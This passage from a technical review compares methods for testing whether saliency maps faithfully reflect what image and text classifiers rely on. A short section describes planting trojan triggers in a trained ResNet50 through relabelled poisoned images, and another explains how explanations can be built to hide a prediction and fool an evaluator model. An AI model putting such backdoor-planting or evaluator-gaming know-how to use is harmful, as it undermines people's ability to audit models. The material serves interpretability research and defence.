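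A perfectly trained evaluator would give the correct probabilities for every set of visible pixels, but random masks with probability ½ leave between 350 and 434 of the 784 pixels visible in nearly every training image. An image with one visible pixel is therefore as far outside this evaluator's training data as a half-grey photograph is outside an ordinary network's. The verdict on L2X is surely right, but smaller differences between very sparse maps may partly reflect this distribution shift. However, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each set of features and report similar results.

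Explanations can also fool the evaluator. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to hide a prediction in an explanation of a film review. One uses how strongly each word is associated with each label. The other queries the evaluator to find a single word that makes it output the desired label. Without access to the evaluator, one can train several models to imitate it and combine their votes. EVAL-X didn't detect that either kind of explanation encoded the prediction.

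Hase and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the evaluator is not the model that does the task, so its scores may not reflect faithfulness to that model. The earlier two-feature example supports them. The original model uses only the weaker feature, B, but an evaluator trained on labels is right 90% of the time from A alone and 80% from B alone. Like ROAR, it therefore gives the better score to the wrong map, the one that marks A.

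Jethani and colleagues also allow the evaluator to be trained to predict a trained model's output instead of the label. Such an evaluator is right 100% of the time from B and 74% from A, so it ranks the two maps correctly. But A still gets substantial credit for predicting B, and an exact copy of B would get full credit even if the model never used it. Conditional replacement has the same weakness.

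### Fine-tuning a copy on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the random masks of EVAL-X but uses them to fine-tune a copy of the model, continuing its training for a while from the original weights. It also limits the test so that it never removes more than the masks did during fine-tuning.

1. Copy the original model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to 10% of their parts removed at random.
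2. For each test input, take the parts that the map ranks highest, for example the top half.
3. Remove a random half of these parts, but never more than 10% of the whole input. Repeat this 50 times with different random choices.
4. Record how far the copy's accuracy falls on average.

In symbols, the score is

$$\mathrm{FFid}^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(y_i = f^{r}(x_i)\big) - P\big(y_i = f^{r}(\chi(x_i))\big)\Big],$$

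where $f^{r}$ is the tuned copy and $\chi$ is the random removal. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels. If the map's top tenth is 102 pixels, the test removes 51 of them. If we take the top half, 512 pixels, a random half of those would be 256, but the limit allows only 102. A second score removes parts from outside the top group, where a small fall counts in the map's favour.

Fine-tuning greatly improves the accuracy of image networks when pixels are missing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original ResNet's accuracy was 73.23% on whole images and 41.81% with a random tenth of the pixels set to zero. After fine-tuning, it was 73.10% on whole images and 72.97% with the missing pixels. A text model for film reviews hardly needed fine-tuning. Without it, accuracy fell only from 82.45% to 79.82% when a tenth of the words were removed.

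To check the test, Zheng and colleagues built sets of maps with a known order of quality. They took a map from a good saliency method and mixed in random noise at six levels, from none to 100%. More noise should make the map worse. The table shows how well four tests recovered this order when removing the most important pixels. A score of 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that also removes a random part of the top group but leaves the original model unchanged.

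| Dataset and maps | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps almost backwards on CIFAR-100. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to masks that reveal the class and to new networks that may not have finished training. When all four tests removed the least important pixels instead, they ranked the maps in exactly the right order on these datasets.

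R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement over plain removal comes from removing less and choosing it at random. Fine-tuning makes a difference only in the second row. For text, plain removal was already nearly perfect, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler tests there. Fine-tuning helped more on sensor readings from boilers. With the least important parts removed, agreement with the known order was 0.22 for plain removal, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

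The known order holds only if the map without noise is better than a random one, since adding noise to a useless map can't make it worse. Noise also breaks up a smooth Grad-CAM map and scatters the mask, so the six maps differ in shape as well as in quality. Still, the order doesn't depend on any theory about which saliency method should perform best.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that the score can show how large the important region is, if the map ranks the parts correctly and parts in the same group matter equally. Suppose the sheep's coat covers 30% of the photograph. The score rises as the top group grows to 20% of the image, because the test removes more wool. From 20% to 30%, the score stays level because the limit keeps removal at a tenth of the image, all of it wool. Beyond 30%, the score falls because some of the removed pixels are grass.

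All these scores come from the tuned copy. Zheng and colleagues argue that tuning preserves the original model's overall way of separating the classes, because the two models have similar accuracy and mostly agree on whole images. But agreement was lower for copies tuned with heavier masking, and two models can agree on whole images while relying on different parts of them.

For example, suppose that features A and B both always equal the label, and the original model outputs A. Random masks sometimes hide A, so fine-tuning pushes the copy towards using B as well. A copy that uses whichever feature is visible gives the same output as the original on every complete input. But when we remove A, the original can only guess while the copy is still always right, so the correct map, which marks A, gets a score of zero. Random masking also rewards a model for spreading its reliance over redundant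 parts of a real photograph, but the effect is weaker because scattered masks of 10% seldom hide a whole coat.

### Retraining only the last layer

Cai and colleagues test saliency maps by keeping the top-ranked pixels, removing the rest and adapting the original model to the altered images. In one version, keep and fine-tune (KAFT), they fine-tune all the weights on 20% of the training data. In another, KAFT-C, they tune only the classification head, the network's last layer. KAFT-C uses 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, which gives the reported 100-fold speed-up over full retraining.

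Cai and colleagues reason that the hidden layers turn pixels into higher-level features, which the head combines into class scores. If a map keeps the pixels that produce the important features, a new head should be able to reuse those features even though much of the image is missing. Unlike a fully retrained network, frozen hidden layers also can't learn to extract new clues.

A companion test, |RAFT-C|, removes the pixels with the largest absolute scores, to avoid the problem with negative scores. It tunes the head in the same way. For a good map, accuracy should stay high in the first test and fall quickly in the second. Cai and colleagues remove between 10% and 90% of the pixels and use the area between the two accuracy curves as the overall score.

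On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL10, Integrated Gradients had the largest area of the three methods tested, and it was the only one whose curves lay clearly on opposite sides of the random curve on all three datasets. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues tested two networks that others had trained, ResNet50 and the vision transformer SwinT. For ResNet50, methods that use a baseline mostly did better than those that don't. The best was a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which averages over noisy copies of the points on the path. When the pixels it ranked highest were kept, accuracy fell only a little, even though the hidden layers had not changed.

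On SwinT, both curves for Integrated Gradients were almost the same as those for random pixels, so its highest-ranked pixels were about as useful to the network as its lowest-ranked ones.

Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The output may stay flat along most of the path from the baseline to the image, so that the average gradient contains mostly uninformative values. In support of this, they note that Integrated Gradients did about as well as multiplying the input by a single gradient. The other possible cause is that effects cancel along the path. Their example is

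$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

at the input $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The two inputs are equal everywhere on the straight path, so the gradient is always zero and both get a score of 0. Yet removing either one alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Noise moves the path off the diagonal and reveals the effect, which would explain why the smoothed version did well on SwinT.

Third, the test may be at fault. SwinT's frozen layers never trained on images with most pixels missing, so distribution shift still affects everything below the head. Tuning the head can reweight the features those layers produce, but it can't restore features disrupted by the blank areas. The map also determines the masks, as in ROAR, and a new head may learn to recognise the masks' outlines if the frozen layers respond to them.

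### Judging a test by the ranking it gives

For their smaller experiments, Cai and colleagues chose three methods whose ranking they could predict from theory. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad because it has an explicit baseline, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient because it averages out noise. Integrated Gradients came first in their tests but not in ROAR, which they count as evidence for their tests and against ROAR.

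The SwinT result makes it hard to use the expected ranking in this way. When ROAR ranked Integrated Gradients below random, Cai and colleagues concluded that ROAR was misleading. When their own test rated Integrated Gradients no better than random, they concluded that the method had failed. Both conclusions may be true, but agreement with theory can't be the reason for both. A disagreement with the expected ranking could be the fault of either the test or the method, so we need other evidence to decide which.

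Their proof about negative scores is an argument against ROAR that doesn't assume Integrated Gradients is good, and the squared difference above shows that Integrated Gradients can fail even in a model we understand completely. The smoothed version's success on SwinT fits their explanation, but it would also be expected if the test favours smoothed maps. The noise levels of Zheng and colleagues offer a less circular check, and applying them to KAFT-C doesn't require a theory of saliency.

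### A feature that the head ignores

Freezing the hidden layers helps only if those layers discard what the original model doesn't use. Suppose the last hidden layer contains one unit equal to A and another equal to B, and the original head gives A a weight of 0 and B a weight of 1. The model then outputs B, as before. For each map, the table shows the accuracy after we tune a new head and the accuracy of the original model on the same inputs.

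| | Correct map (marks B) | Wrong map (marks A) |
|---|---|---|
| Marked feature kept, new head | 80% | 90% |
| Marked feature removed, new head | 90% | 80% |
| Marked feature kept, original head | 80% | 50% |

A new head can give A any weight, so the wrong map does better in both of the tests by Cai and colleagues, as it does with full retraining. If the hidden layer had no unit for A, keeping only A would reduce the new head to chance accuracy, and the correct map would score 80% to the wrong map's 50%.

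Hidden layers often contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Researchers study this information with probes, simple classifiers trained on a frozen model's hidden layers. A newly tuned head is one such probe. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and warn that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the feature it detects. Probes have even recovered information from networks with randomised representations.

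In an ordinary network, the hidden layers and the last layer train together on the same labels, so the last layer will rarely ignore a feature as useful as A. It is more likely to ignore a feature that adds nothing when the whole image is visible. For example, a network may have units for dark coats and for the shape of a cow's head, but give nearly all the weight to the coat units. After a removal test covers the coats, the new last layer can use the shape of the head instead. KAFT-C reduces the effect of redundancy compared with ROAR, because the hidden layers can't learn new features, but the new last layer can still use redundant features that the hidden layers already detect.

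### Training the deployed model on masked inputs

All these tests change a copy of the model or build another one, leaving the deployed model as it was. The remaining proposals train the deployed model itself to handle missing parts of the input before anyone asks for an explanation, so a removal test can use it unchanged.

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 percentage points. When they removed random words at test time, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for ordinary models. With 80% of the words removed, most differences between replacement methods also disappeared, although hiding words through the attention mask and replacing them with zeros still differed by 2.23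 points.

Training on masked texts also changes the results of a search for good explanations. On SNLI, random search found sets of words that slightly raised an ordinary model's confidence. With a model trained on masked texts, the best sets it found lowered confidence by 15.38 points. This fits the suspicion that the rise in the ordinary model came from unfamiliar inputs. But on a dataset of medical evidence, the best search method still found sets of words that raised the confidence of a model trained this way by 20.33 points. This rise need not be an artefact, because removing words that count against the predicted answer could raise any model's confidence.

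Hase and colleagues hoped that the training would make explanations depend on what a model had learned from data rather than on its random seed and prior. They say they can't guarantee that it completely removes the influence of the seed and prior.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extended the idea to every level of masking. Its test follows the same steps as Recursive ROAR, but without any retraining. During fine-tuning, half of each batch stays complete. In the other half, each text has between 0 and 100% of its words masked, at a rate drawn at random for that text. The complete texts are necessary because models trained only on masked texts lost accuracy.

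With this recipe, RoBERTa performed as well as usual on 16 datasets but needed about twice as many rounds of training. On two sets of artificial stories, the larger version of the model failed to converge in up to three of five runs. When every word in a text is masked, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models trained with this recipe met that standard, but ordinary models did not.

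Random masks differ from the masks that a saliency map produces, so Madsen and colleagues added a statistical check. They recorded the model's activations for randomly masked validation texts, then tested whether texts masked according to a map gave activations from the same distribution. The test often detected a difference for ordinary models but found almost none for the specially trained models. Failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that none exists, but ROAR and F-Fidelity have no such check.

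These are the removal scores for RoBERTa, in percent, on the same scale as the Recursive ROAR scores. The older figures come from differently trained models, so the comparison is rough.

| Saliency method | SST-2, new test | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, new test | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, size only | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
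| Integrated Gradients, with sign | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave one word out, with sign | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Search for the best order | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Scores can exceed 100 because a signed ranking puts the words that favour the right answer first. Removing them leaves the words against it, so the model gives the wrong answer more often than it would by guessing. The last method optimises the same score that the table reports, so its lead isn't independent evidence. Leaving out one word at a time also benefits from the training, since it computes its scores by masking words.

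Training a model on masked inputs does not remove redundancy between features. Suppose a model outputs A when A is visible and B when it isn't, and the two always agree. On complete inputs the model uses only A, but masking A never changes its output. Madsen and colleagues therefore still recompute the map after each round, because a faithful map will mark B once A is missing. Every map describes the deployed model, whereas Recursive ROAR computes its later maps from retrained models.

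### Which interventions count

The 2026 paper by Madsen and colleagues, a team at the company Guide Labs, builds this requirement into the definition of faithfulness. The definition has two conditions for a given set of interventions:

- **Agreement:** the scores must predict the effect of each intervention on the output, to within a stated tolerance $\xi$, so that $|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$.
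- **Validity:** the model must have trained on the kind of altered input that the intervention produces, or its training must have included an explicit constraint for such inputs.

Here $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for output $y$, $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in that score after the intervention, and $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ is the change the explanation predicts. Under this definition, greying out part of a photograph can't show that a saliency map of an ordinary classifier is faithful, however well the map predicts the result, because the classifier never trained on grey patches.

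Agreement depends on which interventions we include. For the earlier network that needs only one of two black sheep, a map that scores both at 0 correctly predicts that removing either one alone has no effect, but it fails to predict the effect of removing both. Validity similarly depends on which masks we use, because a particular pattern may still be unlike the random masks the model was trained on.

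Guide Labs applied the definition to Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The model learned from the start by filling in masked words, so the mask token already stands for a missing word. A word's importance is the fall in $\ell_y$ when the mask token replaces that word. Training used about 1.35 trillion tokens, and the model scored within roughly 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Madsen and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give weaker guarantees than training with masking from the start, because fine-tuning has to rearrange existing representations.

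### Models already in use

Training the deployed model on masked inputs resolves both objections, because the altered inputs then resemble its training data and the score describes the model that makes the decisions. Unlike ROAR, the test also works for a single input, and it needs no further training after deployment.

Fine-tuning on masked inputs can't explain the past decisions of a model that was trained in another way. Suppose a court has used a risk model for a year, and a defendant asks which parts of their file led to their score last March. Fine-tuning the model on masked files would produce a second model with different weights. That model might give the same score for other reasons, so to explain the March score we would need to test the original model itself, with suitable controls.

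The court could adopt the second model for future cases, and removal scores would then describe the model it uses. Similarly, if the owner of an image classifier replaced the original with F-Fidelity's tuned copy, the scores would describe the deployed model. Accuracy on whole images would fall by 0.13 points for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 and by 3.34 points for the vision transformer that Zheng and colleagues tested.

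The table lists the proposals in order of how much of the original model they keep.

| Proposal | What someone trains | Training inputs | Whose reliance the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X | A separate evaluator, once | Each part missing with probability ½ | The evaluator's |
| F-Fidelity | All weights of a copy, once | Up to 10% of parts missing at random | The tuned copy's |
| KAFT | All weights of a copy, for each saliency method and level of removal | Only top-ranked parts kept, 20% of the data | The tuned copy's |
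| KAFT-C | The last layer of a copy, for each saliency method and level of removal | Only top-ranked parts kept, 10% of the data | That of the original hidden layers with a new head |
| Counterfactual Training | The model to be deployed | Complete texts, and copies with 5 to 50% of words kept | The deployed model's |
| Faithfulness-measurable models | The model to be deployed | Half complete texts, half with 0 to 100% of words masked | The deployed model's |
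| Steerling-8B | The model to be deployed, from the start | Texts with masked words to fill in | The deployed model's |

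## Benchmarks in which the model's reliance is known in advance

The tests so far start from a finished model and alter its inputs to find out what it relies on. In a ground-truth benchmark, researchers first build a model that can succeed only by using a certain part of the input, then check whether saliency maps mark that part.

### Planting a mark and reassigning the labels

A network that learns to find cancer in X-rays may cheat if some of its training images come from a cancer centre that prints a date in the corner. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, turn this danger into a test. Printing a date on some images isn't enough, because a network could ignore it and look at the tumour. They therefore make the rest of the image less useful first. They keep each label with probability $r$, otherwise swap it for the other one,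 and add the mark according to the new label. A network that ignores the mark then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^{*} = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

Suppose we have 2,000 photographs, half of cows and half of sheep, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap each one's label, so that $r = 0.5$. We then stamp a small date in the corner of every photograph whose new label is "cow". The animal no longer helps predict the label, so a network that ignores the date will be right about half the time on new photographs. If it is right on 190 of 200 test photographs, it must be using the date, because the chance of doing that well by luck is about $10^{-44}$. Even 120 correct answers would happen by luck only about 0.3% of the time.

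With $r = 0.8$, the limit is 80%. A network that reaches 95% still has to use the date, but it may use the animal as well, so we know less about what a correct map looks like.

These benchmarks train a network first and then compute maps for it, whereas ROAR trains a new network after the maps are finished and uses it in place of the one they describe. They don't require removing anything from the test images, so there is no distribution shift. Randomly reassigning the labels also makes informativeness and reliance coincide, because only one part of the photograph is informative and an accurate network must rely on that part.

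Without this step, the supposed ground truth can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its makers had found that a network was accurate on backgrounds alone and concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate on the animals alone.

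A network can use the absence of a mark, too. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has one along the bottom, the network may look only at the top and choose the second class when it finds nothing there. A correct map would then mark an empty strip of sky. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where a mark could have been, and measure the share of the map's total score that falls inside this region $F$:

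$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. For a nearly perfect network trained with $r = 0.5$, they expect a share close to 100%.

### How much of the score falls on the mark

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species with randomly reassigned labels. For each network, they changed part of the images of one class by blurring it, adding noise or a watermark, or shifting its brightness or hue. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate, so they had learned to use the change.

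None of the five saliency methods consistently put nearly all of its score in the right region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its score in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random scores. Maps often highlighted a watermark when it was present but did worse on images where its absence was the evidence.

The share should also rise during training as a network comes to depend on the mark. SHAP's share rose fairly steadily for watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and mark. A mark's visibility should not matter as long as the network still uses the mark. However, SHAP was worse at finding faint watermarks than clear ones, and people need the most help with faint ones.

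In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds became informative again. They used the Shapley formula to divide credit for the network's accuracy between the mark and the bird. A nearly perfect network is right half of the time when it sees neither, always when it sees the mark, and at most a share $r$ of the time when it sees only the bird. The mark's share of the credit is therefore at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. SHAP's scores followed this pattern only for watermarks. The mismatch is weaker evidence against SHAP than the first experiment, because SHAP divides up the network's output for one image, not its accuracy over many.

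Marks can also be planted in text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so that only the articles were useful for predicting the label. A network with an attention layer was over 97% accurate, but in the first run the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. One likely reason is that the layer below had already mixed information from neighbouring words, so attention to a noun could pick up the article in front of it.

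They also tried models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. These models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and the models sometimes picked articles from the wrong half.

Sarpong and Commey recommend a similar protocol, by Bastings and colleagues, for debugging text classifiers. The tester plants words that give away the label, verifies that the trained model uses them, and then checks whether the saliency method ranks them near the top. Verifying this matters when the other words remain informative, because the model could then predict the label without using the planted words.

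### Two networks for the same photographs

Another way to get a known answer is to compare two networks. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the ten kinds of object appears equally often in each of the ten kinds of scene, in a total of 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A dog's pixels should score higher in a saliency map of the first network than in one of the second, and we can expect this without knowing exactly how important the dog is to either network.

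Yang and Kim tested this expectation by removing parts of the images. Without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scene with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%.

They also varied how useful a dog was for recognising scenes. When dogs appeared only in bamboo forests, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing the dog lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this trend closely. The other pixel-scoring methods' scores changed much less, and the dog's outline was always visible in the Guided Backprop maps.

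Zhou and colleagues object that a network can ignore a dog even if dogs predict the scene, because the rest of the image is enough to recognise the scene. The 19-point drop after the dog was removed partly answers this objection, since it shows that the network used the dog in some images. The network still recognised most bamboo forests without a dog, so the benchmark is better for comparing networks than for making claims about a single image.

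A second measure uses only the scene network. Since pasted objects slightly reduce this network's performance, a region should usually score lower when an object covers it than when the original scene is visible. Grad-CAM and plain gradients met this expectation most often.

For a third measure, Yang and Kim adjusted a picture of a dog until adding it to a scene hardly changed any of the network's raw scores. They then counted how often adding the dog changed the region's average saliency by less than 10%. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients gave the dog much higher saliency than the scene behind it in over 80% of cases. This doesn't conclusively show that those methods are wrong, because the effects of different parts of the dog may cancel out. If one half raises a class score by 2 and the other half lowers it by 2, the output doesn't change, but the network reacts to both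 halves and a faithful map would mark them. Yang and Kim kept only the positive saliency values, so their measure can't detect such a cancellation.

### Maps that show where evidence could have been

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combine a retraining test with a ground-truth benchmark. Their retraining test, DiffROAR, keeps the top-ranked share $k$ of the pixels in one copy of the data and the bottom-ranked share in another. It trains a new network on each copy and subtracts the accuracies:

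$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their gradients, which avoids the trouble with negative scores. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the result was below zero whenever $k$ was under 40%, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful to a new network than those with the smallest. Results were positive for a simpler kind of network on photographs of house numbers. They were also positive for networks with adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes.

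A correct map can get a negative DiffROAR score. In the earlier two-feature example, the correct map scores 80% minus 90%, or −10 points, while the wrong map scores +10. Shah and colleagues themselves call the lack of a known answer a key shortcoming of ROAR.

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other contains a square with some lines through it, which is the same for both classes. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the block with the square almost never changed a prediction.

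The gradient maps of ordinary networks marked both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected feature leakage, their term for maps showing where digits appear in other images. To test this, they trained new networks on images that all had the digit on top, and the maps then marked only the digit.

In a simple example, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is the label, +1 or −1, and the other nine numbers are 0. The model adds up the first five numbers and is always right. If the third number is 1, the gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, although the other four are 0 and contribute nothing to the sum. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can show the same pattern, even though its gradient, unlike that of a sum, can vary with the input.

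The gradient describes the model correctly. In the example with ten numbers, writing a 1 in the second position would change the output. A BlockMNIST network likewise has to use both blocks, and adding a small stroke to the square might change its output. But a person who asks which part of this image gave the network its answer wants to see the digit. In the ten-number example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives all the credit to the third number, the only one that differs from the baseline. BlockMNIST therefore shows, without any retraining, that gradients are a poor way to answer one question about reliance.

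### Trojan triggers

A feature can be planted in a network that is already trained. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in a trained ResNet50. A trojan is a planted association between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley face into one in every 3,000 training images, changed the label of these images to "bullfrog", and trained the network for two more rounds. Afterwards, adding the smiley face made the network output "bullfrog" for 95.8% of test images. Planting all 12 trojans lowered accuracy on normal images by 2.9 percentage points.

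They used only patches like the smiley face for the saliency test, each measuring 64 by 64 pixels. They put patches into 100 images and ran 16 saliency methods on the ResNet50 and on VGG19, an older network with the same trojans. Each method's score was the correlation between its map and a mask with ones where the patch was and zeros elsewhere. They used an edge detector as a baseline.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though plain gradients, LIME and three other methods were modestly better than it on average. These results are poor for an easy case, in which the engineer already has an image that contains the trigger. In practice the hard part may be finding such an image, and a saliency map can't help with a trigger that appears in none of the available images.

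Occlusion may have succeeded partly because of the type of trigger. It covers one area at a time, which is ideal for finding a compact patch that determines the output by itself. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that work together.

The mask is also an imperfect record of what the network relies on. Two of the four patch trojans each work on only one class of image. A green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but during training Casper and colleagues also added the star to other images without changing their labels. The network must therefore recognise both the star and the wallet. A faithful map for "orangutan" would mark some of the wallet, which would count as an error because the mask covers only the star.

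### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues' check needs no planted feature, since a map passes if it changes when random numbers replace the trained weights. Passing is weak evidence, because a map can depend on the weights in the wrong way. Suppose a model computes $w_A A + w_B B$ with $w_A = 0$ and $w_B = 1$, and a faulty saliency method gives each feature the other one's weight. The method passes because its scores change whenever the weights do, but it ranks A above B even though the model uses only B. Plain gradients also pass, and Shah and colleagues found that these gradients highlight the empty block in BlockMNIST.

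Yang and Kim's comparison is a stricter version of the same idea. Their second network is trained on a different task instead of having random weights, so we know which way the map should change.

### When the answer key describes the data

In all these benchmarks, the designers decide which pixels matter based on how they made the data. The trained network may have learned to use the data differently, in which case the chosen pixels again differ from those the network relies on.

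The clearest case is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical connection with the label but improves predictions because it lets a model remove noise from another feature. The feature $x_3$ in the earlier three-feature example was one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model uses age to judge whether a reading is unusually high, even though age alone doesn't help to predict the disease.

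Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a case with two features. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2,$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are random noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best model adds up the two features with the weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

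They use variances of 0.8 and 0.5. If we set the correlation to 0.8, the best model is right 96.9% of the time, and we get these values for each feature:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the best model | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Accuracy of the best model that has only this feature | 86.8% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the original model with this feature set to its average | 50% | 86.8% |
| Accuracy of a new model without this feature | 50% | 86.8% |

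The suppressor, $x_2$, has a slightly larger weight than the feature that contains the signal. Removing $x_2$ lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, with or without retraining. It therefore counts as important under both the same-model test and ROAR, and it also does under gradients, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients.

Haufe and colleagues regard this as a fault in all of them. They propose that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if that feature by itself is statistically associated with the label. They argue that people need this property to judge a model against expert knowledge, make discoveries or choose a treatment. In this example, one method with this property multiplies the weights by the covariances of the features, which gives $x_2$ a score of exactly zero.

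A score of zero for $x_2$ misdescribes the model, because changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes the output. A benchmark that treats $x_2$ as unimportant would therefore penalize a faithful map, as ROAR penalizes a correct map in the two-feature example. The cause is slightly different here, because $x_2$ is informative in combination with $x_1$. Association with the label is a third quantity, separate from both reliance and the accuracy that a new model loses.

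Haufe and colleagues fairly point out that a map that correctly reports a hiring model's reliance on sex can't show whether the model favours one sex or uses that input to remove the effect of sex from another feature. In one of their examples, $x_1 = y - x_2$ and the model adds $x_1$ and $x_2$. If $x_2$ changes in the world, $x_1$ changes with it and the output stays the same, but editing only the recorded value of $x_2$ changes the output. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such examples cast doubt on the notion of a model "using a feature".

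Several benchmarks deliberately define the correct answer from the data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as statistical dependence between a feature and the label, and reports that many popular methods do poorly when there are suppressors. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the approach to non-linear image problems in which the correct answer is the positions of small Tetris-like blocks. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats credit for suppressors as an error to reduce. These tests suit someone who wants to learn which features are related to the label, but their results shouldn't count as evidence about faithfulness.

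Other benchmarks aim to test saliency maps against what the model relies on, but they infer that reliance from the model's accuracy. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Its networks reach about 99% accuracy, and the paper concludes from this that they rely on the shape and not on the background. The accuracy shows that the networks use the shapes, but not that they ignore the background, which they may need to separate an outline from the clutter around it.

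Random labels don't fully prevent this either. Some of the marks that Zhou and colleagues planted were changes in brightness or hue. To tell whether part of a photograph has been brightened, a network may have to compare it with the rest, which then works as a suppressor. In that case, a correct map would put some of its score outside the planted region. Detecting a watermark requires less comparison, so the results for watermarks are probably the fairest.

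### Using only part of a mark

High accuracy proves that the network uses something in the planted region, but it may use only one corner of a watermark. How much this matters depends on how the maps are scored. Zhou and colleagues' measure counts any marking inside the region as correct, so a map that marks the wrong corner gets the same full credit as one that marks only the corner the network uses.

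Casper and colleagues' correlation has the opposite problem. Suppose a network recognises a trigger from one quarter of the patch. A perfect map would give those 1,024 pixels a score of 1 and all others 0. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, that map's correlation with the mask for the whole patch is only 0.48. A map that marks the entire patch gets 1, even though the network doesn't use three quarters of it.

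We can narrow this down by covering parts of the patch and checking whether the trojan still works. This is a same-model removal test and has the usual problems, although the original picture under the patch provides a natural replacement for the pixels we remove.

### Birds with removable parts

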